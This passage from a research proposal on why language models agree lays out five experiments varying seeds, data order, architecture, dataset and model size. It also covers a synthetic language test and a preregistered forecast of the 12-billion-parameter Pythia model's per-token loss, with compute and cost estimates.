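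Changing one factor at a time from a single original run would take less compute but could mislead. Yang and Park paired the starting weights from each of ten of their runs with the data orders from all ten. Success depended on the combination, so a run's success did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or its data order with other weights.

Existing evidence disagrees about which factor matters more. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that both had about the same effect on how small models handled unfamiliar kinds of input. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that starting weights leave a more lasting mark, at least in Pythia. They trained a model to favour an animal, had it write lists of numbers, and then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model often came to favour the same animal:

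| What the two Pythia models shared | Trials in which the second model's preference exceeded every control's |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97% |
| Starting weights only | 47% |
| Data order only | 16% |
| Neither | 19% |

The pattern was different in the DataDecide models. The preference transferred in 37% of trials when the models shared starting weights but not a dataset, and in 48% when they shared a dataset but not starting weights.

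As with ordinary seeds, the shared-data view predicts that both effects fade near the loss floor, and the shared-ingredients view predicts almost no difference between runs. A shared order of learning implies that all nine runs acquire skills in the same sequence, even if their predictions for individual words differ. The scaling-limit view predicts that starting weights matter less in wider networks. Researchers could check this by repeating the grid at 14 and 31 million parameters. If networks form shared representations, two runs with different starting weights should be as similar internally as two runs with the same starting weights.

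Such a grid is affordable. By the standard estimate, one run takes:

6 × 160 million parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations

Nine runs take 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, and ten, enough for a full set of ordinary seeds, take 2.9 × 10²¹, about 13% of the operations needed to train the 12-billion-parameter model once. Biderman and colleagues report that a 160-million-parameter run took 1,030 GPU-hours, so ten would take 10,300. At about $3 per GPU-hour, the price implied by their $10 million estimate for 25 copies of the suite, ten runs would cost around $30,000.

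Shorter runs would answer some of the questions for much less money. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* repeats only the first 10,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 50 steps through an early transition. Each run of that length costs about $200, so a grid of nine would cost about $2,000. The grid would cover the stage at which runs diverge and the start of their slow reconvergence, but not where they end up.

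### Experiment 3: architectures and datasets

Michaelov and colleagues varied the architecture but kept the text the same. The third experiment would vary both to find out which accounts for more of the agreement between models.

Their 18 models provide the first third of the design. Researchers could add two datasets, one of human English from other sources, such as books and encyclopaedias, and one written entirely by a language model. Training each architecture on each new dataset with three seeds would require 18 more runs. Together, at about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations each, these would use an eighth of the compute of one 160-million-parameter Pythia run. All the models would need to divide text into the same tokens, because the KL divergence between their predictions is otherwise undefined.

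The baseline is the divergence between models that differ only in random seed. If this is 0.05 nats, and the divergence is 0.06 between architectures and 0.20 between datasets, then changing the architecture would add 0.01 nats and changing the dataset would add 0.15. The models compared should have equal loss on a mixture of all three kinds of text, so that a difference in quality is not mistaken for an effect of architecture or data.

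They should also check how much of the agreement remains after removing what word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning can predict.

The shared-data and shared-ingredients views both predict that the dataset will matter, but the shared-data view also implies that models should disagree more the more their datasets' distributions differ. Researchers can estimate that difference beforehand from n-gram frequencies. On this view, two collections of human English with similar statistics should produce similar models even if they share no documents. A sceptic who attributes agreement to the particular files that developers share would expect agreement to drop more.

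A substantial effect of architecture would count against Betker's claim that the dataset decides everything, but it would be compatible with a scaling limit, since each architecture could have its own. The shared-representations view predicts that networks will be similar internally across all nine combinations, and more similar as they grow. To test the effect of growth, researchers would need to repeat some combinations at a larger size. If there is a shared order of learning, skills should appear in much the same sequence wherever their relative frequencies are similar.

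### Experiment 4: text with nothing easy to learn first

If models learn patterns in the same order because some patterns are more common or simpler than others, removing those differences should remove the shared order. Hacohen and colleagues found that the shared order disappeared with some artificial images, but language models would have to be tested separately.

Researchers could invent a language with 1,000 independent rules, each determining which symbol follows a particular combination of earlier symbols. In the flat version, all the rules would be equally common and equally complex, and none would help a model learn another. In the graded version, the rules would be the same but their frequencies would follow a power law, as the quantization model assumes for real skills. They would train small transformers of four sizes on each version, with 20 seeds per size. Each seed would need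 its own data order, because a shared order could happen to put some rules early in every run.

The main measurement is the rank correlation between two runs' orders of learning. If frequency and complexity cause the shared order, the correlation should be near zero in the flat version. The graded version is the control. If runs on it did not share an order either, the artificial language would be a poor model of real text, and the experiment would show little.

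The same runs can test whether a weak model forecasts a strong one. Suppose a small model has learned 100 of the 1,000 rules and a large one has learned 500. If they learned independently, they would share about 50 rules. If the small model's rules were a subset of the large one's, they would share 100. The explanation that models learn in a shared order predicts an overlap of about 50 in the flat version and close to 100 in the graded one.

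If models still learned in much the same order in the flat version, that order would have to come from something else, such as the transformer design, which would support the shared-ingredients view. The shared-data view is about where training ends, so it predicts that fully trained models will agree in both versions, whatever order they learned in. The scaling-limit view predicts that, in both versions, runs will differ less as networks get wider. If representations converge, trained networks should also arrange the rules in similar ways internally, however different their training paths were.

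### Experiment 5: a forecast registered in advance

The fifth experiment tests forecasting directly. Researchers would use only models with fewer than 1 billion parameters to predict the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's loss on each token of a new text, and would publish the predictions before running the large model.

The 12-billion-parameter model is already public, so the text must be newer than the registered method. Otherwise, a forecaster could adjust the method after seeing the answers. Michaelov and colleagues tested only words that are a single token in every model, in sentences that do not occur in the training data, and the same rules would suit this experiment.

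A simple method is to average each token's loss over the seeds at each model size, plot the averages against the logarithm of model size, and extend the trend. If the loss on a token falls from 5.0 nats at 70 million parameters to 3.9 at 410 million, a straight line gives about 1.8 at 12 billion. This method would miss a token whose loss stays flat in all the small models and then drops in larger ones.

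The forecast must beat a baseline built from word frequency and n-gram probabilities, because every model predicts rare words less accurately than common ones. For a fair comparison, this baseline should also use the small models' losses. Researchers would measure how strongly each small model's losses depend on the word statistics, then extrapolate that dependence to 12 billion parameters.

It would also help to know how accurate a forecast could be. The losses of Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model trained on deduplicated text in a different order would give a rough upper limit, since Pythia has no second seed at that size. If those losses explain 95% of the variation in the target's losses, the small models explain 90% and the word statistics explain 70%, then the small models have closed 80% of the gap between the word statistics and the upper limit.

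Forecasts should be scored separately on rare words and facts. Biderman and colleagues found that, from about training step 65,000, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters answered questions more accurately when the relevant terms were common in the training text. Smaller models mostly did not show this pattern, so a forecast based on them could be accurate on average and still fail on factual knowledge.

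If small models forecast a larger model's behaviour clearly better than word statistics do, that would support a shared order of learning, especially if the gain came from tokens that the small models had begun to predict well. If networks approach a shared limit, forecasts should improve steadily as researchers add larger models to the fit. The shared-representations view implies that adding the small models' internal states to their outputs would improve the forecast. Under the shared-data view, forecasts should be poor on tokens where the small models' excess loss is still high.

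To test whether the forecasts depend on shared ingredients, researchers could use the same small Pythia models to forecast the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which Liu and colleagues used in their study of learning order. Pythia and OLMo 2 divide text into different tokens, so researchers would need to compare the probabilities of whole words. If the small models forecast OLMo 2 nearly as well as they forecast the largest Pythia model, their accuracy does not depend on ingredients particular to Pythia. It could still depend on ingredients common to the whole industry.

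### Results that would count against each view

The shared-data view would be hard to defend if models trained on the same text still disagreed as their excess loss approached zero, or if architecture mattered more than the dataset. Of the five experiments, only the one with the artificial language lets models get that close to zero excess loss, because researchers know the language's true probabilities.

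A ratio well above 1 at equal loss would count against a strict shared order of learning. A forecast no more accurate than one based on word frequencies would also count against it, although a poor method of extrapolation could produce the same result. If the order persisted in the flat language, models might still share it, but frequency and simplicity would not be the reason.

The scaling-limit view requires differences between seeds and between sizes to shrink as networks grow. It would fail if those differences stayed constant in properly scaled runs, or if the new runs with 20 tokens per parameter did not follow the same training curve.

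If networks made equally accurate predictions from representations no more alike than chance, shared representations could not explain why the networks behave similarly. Yang and Park's cities are a small example of runs with similar losses but different representations, though the shared-representation explanation mainly concerns much larger networks trained on more varied data.

If models with different architectures, trained on unrelated human text, still agreed strongly, that would count against the explanation that weaker models can forecast stronger ones because they share an architecture and training data. If the agreement persisted when the architecture changed but disappeared when the text changed, shared data would explain it rather than shared architecture.

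| Experiment | Shared data target | Shared order of learning | Shared scaling limit | Shared representations | Shared ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sizes at equal loss | No firm prediction far from the floor | Ratio close to 1 | Ratio above 1, falling as the small model grows | Ratio above 1, falling as internal similarity rises | Low ratio within Pythia, high between families |
| 2. Starting weights and data order | Both effects fade near the floor | Same sequence of skills in every run | Starting weights matter less in wider networks | Internal similarity does not depend on shared starting weights | Almost no difference between runs |
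| 3. Architectures and datasets | Disagreement follows the difference in text; architecture hardly matters | Sequence survives if skill frequencies are similar | Each architecture may have its own limit | Internal similarity survives both changes and grows with size | Changing either reduces agreement |
| 4. Flat artificial language | Fully trained models agree | Shared order disappears | Wider networks vary less | Trained networks arrange the rules alike | Shared order remains |
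| 5. Registered forecast | Little gain where small models have high excess loss | Clear gain on tokens the small models have begun to learn | Gain rises steadily with the size of the small models | Internal states improve the forecast | Gain is much smaller for OLMo 2 |
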